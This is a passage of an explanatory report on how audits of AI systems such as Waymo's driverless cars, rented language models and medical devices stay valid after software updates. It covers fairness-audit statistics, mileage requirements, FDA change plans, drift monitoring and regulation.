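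Neither side's statement shows whether the fix worked. By Waymo's dates, the fault was active for about two months before the fix, and the period after it lasted almost a year. If NHTSA had counted 40 incidents before the fix and 60 after, the monthly number would have fallen from about 20 to as few as 5, even though most incidents came later. The total in the filing is confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures. Waymo's reply is also inconclusive because it relies on citations, and not every incident leads to a citation. The first known incident, on September 22, did not. The months since March also include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

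The later incidents may also have other causes. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one on January 12. A driverless Waymo in Austin stopped for a bus and waited while its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Someone who tested only the corrected software, without the remote assistants, could not have predicted this error.

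### One model name, thirteen months apart

Waymo owns its cars and decides when to change their software. Many organisations instead rent a model from a provider and send requests over the internet to that model by name. Facchini examined what happens to an audit in that situation, using the task of deciding whether to invest in a start-up and how much. This task isn't safety-critical, since a bad answer loses money and opportunities but doesn't injure anyone.

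Facchini sent 248,400 requests to models from five providers in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. Each request contained a pitch and a founder profile. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The names signalled gender and origin. The universities were Harvard, Oxford, Tsinghua and less prestigious ones in the same three countries. Each run of a model covered 216 founder profiles, each repeated 25 times.

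Only one of the four models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. Given exactly the same prompts, it gave founders from famous universities €16,950 more on average in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. A premium for French names over white American ones disappeared. A joint test of nine such effects found that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005).

The evidence for each separate change is weaker. Facchini used only 36 founder names, and when the analysis allows for differences between names and for the number of tests, none of the nine changes is significant by itself. The cause is unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it runs the model or served a different model under the same name. Which of these happened can't be determined from the outputs, and the 2025 responses came without a record of which model had produced them.

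A repeat five weeks later gave almost the same result for GPT-4.1, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain the fall in the university premium. Other models' results changed more. Over those five weeks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 increased its premium for famous universities from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations of the amounts, and this change did pass the strict test.

The four successor models kept the bias, but its size or form changed in each. All 16 runs on the main pitch favoured founders from famous universities, and in October, when six models judged six pitches each, the effect was significant in 33 of the 36 combinations. The older DeepSeek model funded the two groups of founders at rates 7 percentage points apart, and gave funded founders from famous universities about €30,000 more. With its successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points in favour of founders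 from famous universities, while the difference in amounts fell to about €9,000. An auditor who relied on the old result would have looked for the bias mainly in the amounts, rather than in the decision whether to fund. For three of the four pairs, the measurements were also a year apart, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the new model from other changes over that year.

### Version drift, product drift and notice

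Facchini distinguishes two ways in which a rented model can change. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model under the same name but changes how it runs, for example its safety filters, default settings or computing infrastructure. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google disclosed this in its changelog, but not in the model's responses.

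Facchini also compared the notice that providers promise before they retire a generally available model with what happened to the models in the study.

| Provider or host | Stated notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is still available |
| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
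| Google | None for stable versions | About 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. The providers make their promises in documentation they can edit, and none of the contracts guarantees a stable model. Even the longest notice period is only half the year for which New York accepts an audit. Retirement notices also don't cover changes in a model's behavior before it is retired. OpenAI says its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

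### Where the evidence is anchored

Facchini uses these results to develop a theory of "evidence anchoring". According to this theory, how long an audit result stays useful depends on whether the property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and on whether the organisation accountable for the system controls changes to it or someone else does. In the investment study, the bias belonged to the class, probably because the models learned from similar data, while the providers controlled the models. The bias therefore persisted, but the evidence about its size became outdated whenever a provider changed a model.

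The theory is plausible, but the study tests only this one combination of answers. Facchini also arrived at the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those rounds fit it but don't independently test it.

For safety, the distinction between a class of models and a single model matters mainly because findings about one version may not carry over to the next. Camera networks trained mostly on daylight images tend to miss dark vehicles, and that may remain true through several generations of software, but a finding that a car detects a dark vehicle from 90 metres applies only to the version tested. A regulator usually needs findings about the specific version, because a car that brakes somewhat later can hit something an earlier version would have avoided.

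Cars also differ from rented language models because their braking software normally runs on board, so the manufacturer can record each change when it is installed. A hospital that rents a triage model over the internet is in much the same position as Facchini's investor, because it answers to patients for a system that a provider can change overnight.

### Updates that preserve a property

Banning updates is not a workable way to keep an audit valid, because a ban would also block fixes such as Waymo's in November. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) instead ask which updates a company could make without changing the audited property.

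The company gives the auditor a random sample of cases with the current model's decisions and declares a class of models it may want to switch to. The auditor estimates the property and looks for models in the declared class that share it. Ajarra and Basu call the set of these models the prospect class. A weak auditor has to find one model in this set, while a strong auditor has to find all of them and leave out every model that changes the property. Both are allowed small errors, with a small probability of larger ones.

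The main property in the paper is statistical parity, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

μ(f) = | P( f(x) = 1 given group A ) − P( f(x) = 1 given group B ) |

If a bank approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, the difference in approval rates, μ, is 0.10. A new model that approves 30% of group A and 20% of group B has the same μ and belongs to the prospect class, although it rejects far more people.

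An earlier approach required the updated model to give the same answers on the audit cases as it did before the update. Ajarra and Basu consider this too restrictive, because fixing those answers can determine the model almost completely and leave the company hardly any freedom to update it. Their method requires the updated model to preserve only the audited property.

This is also why auditing can be easier than learning the model. To estimate one approval rate to within a percentage point, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs at most about 9,600 random cases, however complex the model is. Reconstructing the model generally takes more cases the more flexible it is. The advantage shrinks when the auditor must audit many possible updated versions at once, because an error that is unlikely for any one version becomes likely for at least one of them. Ajarra and Basu therefore introduce an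 "SP dimension", which measures how complex the permitted updates are with respect to statistical parity, and use it to bound the number of cases needed.

Preserving an average may not be enough to keep a system safe. Suppose a braking system misses 2% of stationary vehicles, nearly all of them motorcycles. An update that detects the motorcycles but misses an equal number of school buses leaves the average at 2%. An auditor could define a separate property for each type of vehicle and each set of conditions, but each property would need its own test cases. The company also has to declare the possible updates in advance, which is difficult when it doesn't yet know what it will have to fix.

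### Comparing the old and new versions

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) studies a way to isolate the effect of an update. The auditor keeps a frozen copy of the original model and runs it and the updated model on the same fresh cases in each reporting period, so any difference between their results comes from the update. Comparing the new audit result with the old one would mix the effect of the update with that of any drift in the inputs between audits.

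Their measure is the change in the gap between two groups, averaged over T periods:

D = (1/T) Σ ( |gap of the updated model| − |gap of the frozen model| )

The gap can be, for example, the difference between the two groups in the share of sick patients that a model detects. A negative D means that updating reduced the gap. This isn't always an improvement, because a model can also reduce the gap by detecting fewer sick patients in the group that did better.

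A less obvious problem is that using absolute values can make an audit understate how much a gap has grown. Suppose the frozen model detects 50% of cases in both groups, while the updated one detects 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the gap has grown by 5 points. With 2,000 cases from the first group and 500 from the second, the frozen model's two measured rates will rarely be exactly equal. Because a difference in either direction counts as a gap, the auditor measures an average gap of about 2 points where none exists. The updated model's measured gap has almost no such error, so the measured increase is only about 3 points. Averaging over ten periods reduces the random scatter to about a third but doesn't reduce this error, so it makes the auditor more confident in a figure that is too low.

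The choice of statistical interval also matters. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits, each with 1,250 cases in every period, and calculated two kinds of 95% interval from the same data. The two intervals had the same width but different positions. An audit was conclusive if the whole interval fell within one of three ranges: a reduction of more than half a percentage point, an increase of more than half a percentage point, or anything in between.

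| Interval | Contained the true change | Correct conclusions | Wrong conclusions | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 92.2% | 78 | 3 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 84.6% | 376 | 43 | 1,581 |

The basic interval produced nearly five times as many correct conclusions, but the share of conclusions that were wrong rose from about 4% to 10%. Thirteen of the wrong conclusions were that disparity had fallen when it had not. These are exploratory simulations of selected cases, so the percentages don't apply to audits in general. But a company that is allowed to choose the interval after seeing the data can sometimes turn an inconclusive audit into a favourable one.

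Running both versions on the same cases carries over well to safety. A comparison of failure rates needs no absolute values, so that source of bias disappears. It also reveals failures that a total would hide. In this invented example, an auditor replays 10,000 recorded encounters with stationary vehicles:

| | New version brakes | New version doesn't brake |
|---|---|---|
| Old version brakes | 9,970 | 10 |
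| Old version doesn't brake | 18 | 2 |

Failures fall by 40%, from 20 to 12. If both versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would still occur about 18% of the time, so the improvement may be due to chance. The new version also fails in ten encounters that the old one handled. An engineer should examine each of those ten before the release, even though total failures fell. As with the Tempe reruns, the recordings show only whether the new version starts to brake, not what happens next.

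### The 275 million miles

For deaths, even 10,000 encounters are far too few. Suppose an auditor wants to show that driverless cars kill fewer than 1.09 people per 100 million miles, roughly the US rate for human drivers in the mid-2010s. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). For 95% confidence this has to be at most 0.05 when λ is 1.09 per 100 million miles, which means

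n ≥ −ln 0.05 / λ = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

NHTSA estimated in October 2025, when it opened its first school-bus investigation, that Waymo was driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years. A fleet driving five times as much would need about half a year.

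The formula assumes that λ stays constant, and a software update can change it. Waymo's faulty August release was in wide use for about eight weeks, from mid-September to mid-November. At two million miles a week, that is 16 million miles, about 6% of the requirement. If nobody died in that time, an auditor could be 95% confident only that the release caused fewer than about 19 deaths per 100 million miles, 17 times the human rate. A company that updates its software every two months may therefore never collect enough miles on any one version, even if all its versions are very safe.

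### What survives an update

The strictest rule would discard all earlier miles whenever the software changes. This would treat the correction of a typing error like a new braking system, and it would penalise a company for fixing faults. The most lenient rule would count all earlier miles towards the new version. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, but none of those miles were driven with the August release, which let cars pass stopped school buses.

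An auditor can give partial credit if the update affects only some situations. Suppose it changes the car's behaviour in 1% of its miles, for example those near buses, and the old version has driven 275 million miles without a death. The old miles still count for the other 99%. For the affected situations, the auditor needs 1% of 275 million, or 2.75 million new miles near buses without a death. Write λ₁ for the deaths per mile of overall driving that come from unaffected situations and λ₂ for those from affected ones. With n still 275 million, the chance of no deaths in either set of miles is

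e^(−λ₁n) × e^(−λ₂n) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)n)

so the original limit holds again for the total rate. The company can also collect the 2.75 million miles faster by driving more often near buses or by using a simulator, if the auditor accepts that the simulated buses and children behave realistically.

The audit's validity then depends on showing that the other 99% is unaffected. One way is to run both versions on recorded drives and compare their decisions. If they make the same decisions throughout a million randomly chosen miles, the auditor can be 95% confident that they differ fewer than three times per million miles. Human drivers have about one death per 92 million miles, and over that distance the two versions could still differ about 275 times. If a few of those differences caused deaths, the new version would have a higher death rate than human drivers.

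The auditor therefore also needs to show from the design that the rest of the software is unchanged and receives the same inputs as before. For the anti-blocking feature, Waymo's August release would have met the first condition but not the second. A retrained network generally can't meet even the first. Retraining only one component helps only if the components that use its output still get inputs they have been tested for.

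Other kinds of evidence differ in what makes them outdated and how long they take to replace. Ford's reasons for the 65 mph rule remain relevant until Ford changes the rule or the sensors that made it necessary. A mathematical proof about a collision-avoidance network such as ACAS Xu no longer applies once any weight changes, but a verifier can now attempt a new proof within two minutes. Road mileage can keep part of its value as evidence after an update, but replacing the lost part takes months or years.

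Mileage can also become weaker evidence when the software hasn't changed. Miles driven in Texas provide little evidence of how the system will perform in snow, and miles driven with experienced remote assistants provide little evidence of how it will perform with a newly hired team. An auditor should record these conditions along with the software version, because a later reader who sees the same version number may otherwise assume the old miles still count.

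## How can a changing system be kept under audit?

If an auditor starts again after every release, the company will often have replaced the audited version before the audit is finished. A regulator can avoid this by agreeing in advance which changes the company may make, or by forbidding changes. American medical regulators have done a lot of work on approving changes in advance, while aviation regulators prefer to freeze the software. An auditor can also monitor the system in service and repeat any parts of the audit that new events may have made outdated.

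### Approving changes before anyone makes them

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally needs a new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the manufacturer keeps retraining the device's software, it could have to apply again for each version. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no further application. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

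In an earlier version of this guidance, from December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts:

- A description of modifications lists each planned change and how often it will happen. It also states whether a person or the software makes the change, and whether every hospital gets the same one.
- A modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
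- An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Retraining on more data from the same kind of patient or adding support for another make of scanner may qualify. The protocol should also specify what triggers retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or observed drift.

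The maker has to compare each new version with both the original device and the version it would replace. If it compared only with the version being replaced, small losses could add up. Five updates that each lost two percentage points of sensitivity, the share of sick patients the device detects, would lose ten points in total. If a change fails its test, the maker has to record the failure and drop the change, unless it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Departing from the plan can make it illegal to sell the device.

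The FDA approves the method for changing a device before the new version exists, which is a weakness for an auditor. The agency doesn't intend to review changes that follow the plan, so the test results it would have received stay in the maker's files. Plans can also allow a device to adapt differently at each hospital, so a finding from one hospital may not hold at another with the same product.

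Few devices have such a plan. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found 43 among 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Only 72% of the plans had all four recommended elements on public record, including how the maker will notify users. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. Together, the two counts would leave only 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 combined, so the studies probably counted differently.

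### A lung-scan program and its second version

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it with a change plan. Fibresolve's second version adds a network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When these are missing, the program uses the first version.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, ran both versions of the system on the same 300 patients. Of the 83 who had the disease, the first version detected 34 and the second 37. Of the 217 who did not, the first correctly cleared 188 and the second 191. The versions disagreed about ten patients and, given these totals, the second was right about eight of them and the first about two. If the versions were equally good, a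 split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the improvement modest and not statistically significant.

The second version was acceptable if its sensitivity was less than 10 percentage points below the first version's. The first version detected only 41% of the sick patients, so a 10-point loss would cut detections by almost a quarter. The result was well within this limit, with a 95% interval of −1.2 to +9.1 points for the change in sensitivity. But an auditor should check the size of the margin as well as whether the update passed, because a later update could lose more sensitivity and still pass.

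The 300 cases came from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018, and the maker had already used them to test the first version. Using a fixed set makes the comparison fair, but it can't show how either version performs on today's patients and scanners. The set also becomes less informative with repeated use, because a maker that tries many versions will tend to keep those that happen to suit these 300 cases. At least one of the paper's authors is affiliated with the maker, IMVARIA.

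### Freezing the model

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, whose training ends before deployment, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation and needs additional oversight. The delayed industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 will at first cover only supervised models trained offline. EASA's 2024 concept paper initially excludes learned components from the two highest assurance levels, which apply to functions whose failure would have the worst consequences.

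Freezing the software keeps earlier evidence about it relevant. A proof about a collision-avoidance network continues to apply, and every flight adds to the record of the same version. But freezing also preserves faults. If Waymo's software had been frozen, its cars would have kept passing stopped school buses. The system's surroundings also keep changing, and EASA warns that a learned system's protection against attackers may degrade faster than that of standard aviation technology.

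The medical and aviation approaches are more similar than they appear, because a device that its maker retrains once a year stays the same between updates, which gives an outsider time to test each version. Auditing is difficult mainly when a device learns continuously, because the model has changed by the time an auditor has a result.

### Monitoring in service

EASA calls for the automatic checks mentioned earlier in three of its objectives, which cover inputs (EXP-05), outputs (EXP-06) and confidence (EXP-07). The system has to check both the range and the distribution of its inputs.

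A range check can detect a problem from a single input, such as a speed reading of 400 mph. A distribution check needs many inputs, because readings can be ordinary individually but unusual as a group. For example, 72 mph is an ordinary reading, but it might be unusual for half of a month's readings to exceed 70 mph. Both checks are fairly simple for a few numerical inputs. For images, EASA suggests a separate component that estimates whether an input resembles the data the system was designed for.

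Output checks detect impossible results, such as a vehicle that jumps 50 metres between two camera frames, but they miss plausible but wrong results. Confidence checks miss high-confidence errors. Low confidence can also look normal, because a detection confidence of 0, as in Philadelphia, is presumably also the value on an empty road.

EASA's continuous safety assessment covers longer periods. Before the system enters service, the applicant decides which data to record (SA-02) and sets metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods (SA-03). The data should include near misses as well as accidents, and the applicant can use it to update the original safety analysis. Setting the thresholds early matters because a company that has already seen poor results could choose thresholds that those results meet.

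### A drift test on one variable

Suppose that in the data used for an audit, 20% of a fleet's encounters with stationary vehicles happened at night. The fleet now records 400 encounters a week, and the auditor wants an alarm if the share changes. If nothing has changed, the weekly share varies by chance with a standard error of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02

An alarm outside 1.96 standard errors, which means below 16.1% or above 23.9%, goes off falsely in about 5% of weeks. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

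1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

With 30 such variables, the auditor should expect one or two false alarms every week, and people soon stop investigating them.

Wider limits of 13.4% and 26.6% reduce the chance of a false alarm from one variable to about 5% per year, but they also delay real alarms. If the true share rises to 25%, the narrow limits have about a 69% chance of detecting it in any given week, and the wide limits only about 23%. In a very large fleet, alarms can instead be triggered by changes too small to matter. With a million encounters a week, the narrow limits would set off an alarm at 20.1%.

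Testing each variable separately can also miss a change in how the variables combine. Suppose 20% of encounters happen at night, 10% happen in rain, and 2% happen at night in rain. If all the encounters in rain later happen at night, the share with both rises to 10%. The separate tests detect no change if the overall shares for night and rain are still 20% and 10%.

### Harmless drift and harmful change

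A drift alarm shows that the inputs have changed, which doesn't necessarily make the system less safe. If a car misses one stationary vehicle in 1,000 both by day and at night, a larger share of night driving doesn't change its overall miss rate. If it misses one in 1,000 by day but one in 100 at night, raising the share of night driving from 20% to 25% increases the overall rate from 0.28% to about 0.33%. An auditor who knows the error rate in each condition can calculate how a change in the mix of conditions affects the overall rate.

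The opposite case is more dangerous. The pneumonia model described earlier predicted a low risk for patients with asthma because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital ran short of beds and stopped doing this, the patients' records and the model's predictions would look the same as before. More of these patients would die, but monitors of inputs, outputs and confidence would raise no alarm. The hospital could discover the change only by comparing predictions with the patients' outcomes.

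### A sepsis model that never worked as claimed

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18% of stays.

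A drift monitor that used the model's first months at the hospital as its baseline could have missed this problem, because the model may have performed just as poorly then. An audit therefore needs to test the model on local cases with known outcomes before monitoring starts.

The pandemic then changed which patients were in hospital. Across 24 US hospitals, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% in the spring of 2020, and Michigan switched the model off that April. The alert rate was useful because it was available before any diagnoses were. But it couldn't show how many of the additional alerts were false, because the remaining patients were also sicker.

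In 2024, another Michigan team showed that outcomes can also mislead. The model looked quite accurate when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but its accuracy was close to chance when they counted only those made before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Its inputs included signs of what the doctors were already doing, so a good accuracy figure from everyday use may have partly measured the doctors' judgment. Successful alerts can also make the model look less accurate than it is, because early treatment may prevent the sepsis and make the alert look false.

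According to *From Bench to Bedside*, the FDA issued draft guidance in 2025 that discusses plans for monitoring devices for data drift after they are sold.

### Repeating an audit after events

A fixed date for the next audit is easy to enforce but has little to do with when a system changes. Facchini recommends linking re-audits to changes, obliging providers to announce them, and identifying the model version in every response. An agreement between an auditor and a company could specify what each event requires:

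| Event | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|
| New software version | Comparison with the old version, and tests of every component that uses a changed output |
| New city, hospital or type of road | A local test with known outcomes |
| Changed staffing or procedures | Tests that include the people involved |
| Drift alarm | Accuracy on recent cases |
| Accident or near miss | A rerun of the decision and a search for similar cases |

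Organisations that rent a model can ask for version pinning, where the provider keeps serving one exact version until the customer agrees to switch. Pinning does not prevent the provider from retiring the model, and the customer has to trust that the version stays the same. The customer can check this by sending the same set of inputs every day and comparing the answers. If an unannounced change affects 1% of answers, a set of 299 randomly chosen inputs has a 95% chance of including at least one whose answer is affected. This works best if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. Otherwise, the customer first has to measure how much the answers vary when the model has not changed.

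Engineers run each new version on a regression suite, which is a set of inputs with known correct answers. They add a case after every accident so that an old fault can't return unnoticed. The suite misses any fault that none of its cases covers. The auditor should keep some of the cases secret so that the company can't tune the model to pass them.

### Comparing explanations across versions

Two versions of a system can give the same answers for different reasons. If the old version recognised stopped cars by their shape and the new one recognises them by their hazard lights, both would get the same score on a regression suite that has no stopped cars with their hazard lights off. Comparing the two versions' explanations might reveal the change before it causes an accident. The comparison also doesn't require data on outcomes, which can take weeks to arrive in a hospital.

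Christopher Duckworth and colleagues published a related test in 2021, using a model that predicted which emergency patients a hospital would admit. Its AUC fell from 0.86 before the pandemic to 0.83 during it, and changes in the SHAP values indicated that the model needed retraining. They present tracking SHAP values as a complement to other measures of drift, so the study is weak evidence that explanations reveal drift earlier than accuracy does.

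False alarms are likely too, because retraining alone can reorder SHAP rankings, as Caraker and colleagues found. An engineer can measure this instability by retraining the old version several times with different random seeds. A difference between the old and new versions deserves attention only if it is larger than the differences among these retrained copies. Both versions must use the same SHAP baseline. Even then, a large difference only suggests what to test.

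### When EU law treats a changed system as new

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider specified in advance in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

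The EU AI Act's approach to planned changes resembles the FDA's change plans, but for most uses in Annex III the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outside body approves the changes. The Act also makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system its legal provider, which could affect a hospital that retrains a triage model on its own patients' data.

After sale, the provider must follow a written monitoring plan and collect data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it. The provider must also report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. These duties are subject to the same delays, and the same exceptions for cars and aircraft, as the Act's other high-risk rules. The Act does not set a general limit on how far performance may fall.

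### Safety cases with alarms

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, connects monitoring to the safety case by attaching safety performance indicators to the claims in the case. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it means that a claim may no longer be true.

Suppose one claim is that a driverless car detects stationary vehicles at night from at least 90 metres. The indicator could be the share of encounters in which the car first detects the vehicle from less than 90 metres away, with a threshold of one in 1,000. The company can calculate this from ordinary drives, without waiting for a crash. If the share rises to three in 1,000, the company has to fix the car, restrict where it drives, or show that a shorter distance is still safe. Another indicator could be how often remote assistants answer incorrectly, as one did in the Austin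 school-bus case.

This indicator has a serious weakness, because if the car never detects a vehicle, the log may contain no encounter to count. The company needs a second source, such as people who review randomly chosen video. It also needs indicators for the assumptions behind the case, as well as for the car's performance.

### What monitoring costs and who controls it

Monitoring inputs takes little work once the software exists, but checking outcomes can take a lot of staff time. Suppose a sepsis model has been detecting 80% of cases, and a hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 70%. The hospital would need about 137 patients with sepsis. If 7% of patients develop it, someone has to review nearly 2,000 records, which takes about 330 hours at ten minutes each. A hospital with 850 admissions a week would have enough patients in less than three weeks, but one with 50 would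 need about nine months. Small hospitals would do better to pool their results, provided they use the same version of the model.

The stronger objection is that the audited party usually runs these checks. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that practical guidance for systems in operation is still vague or relies on processes that developers and operators lead. A company can define an encounter narrowly, set a generous threshold or leave out inconvenient data. But it has the best access and can react within hours, so it makes little sense to take the monitoring away from it.

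An outside auditor can test a company's monitoring of its system. The company fixes its metrics and thresholds in advance and sends the raw results to the auditor automatically. The auditor compares a random sample of the results with the original records, and occasionally adds known failures to a copy of the data without telling the people who review it. If the monitoring catches all 20 randomly chosen failures of one kind, the auditor can be 95% confident that it catches at least 86% of failures of that kind.
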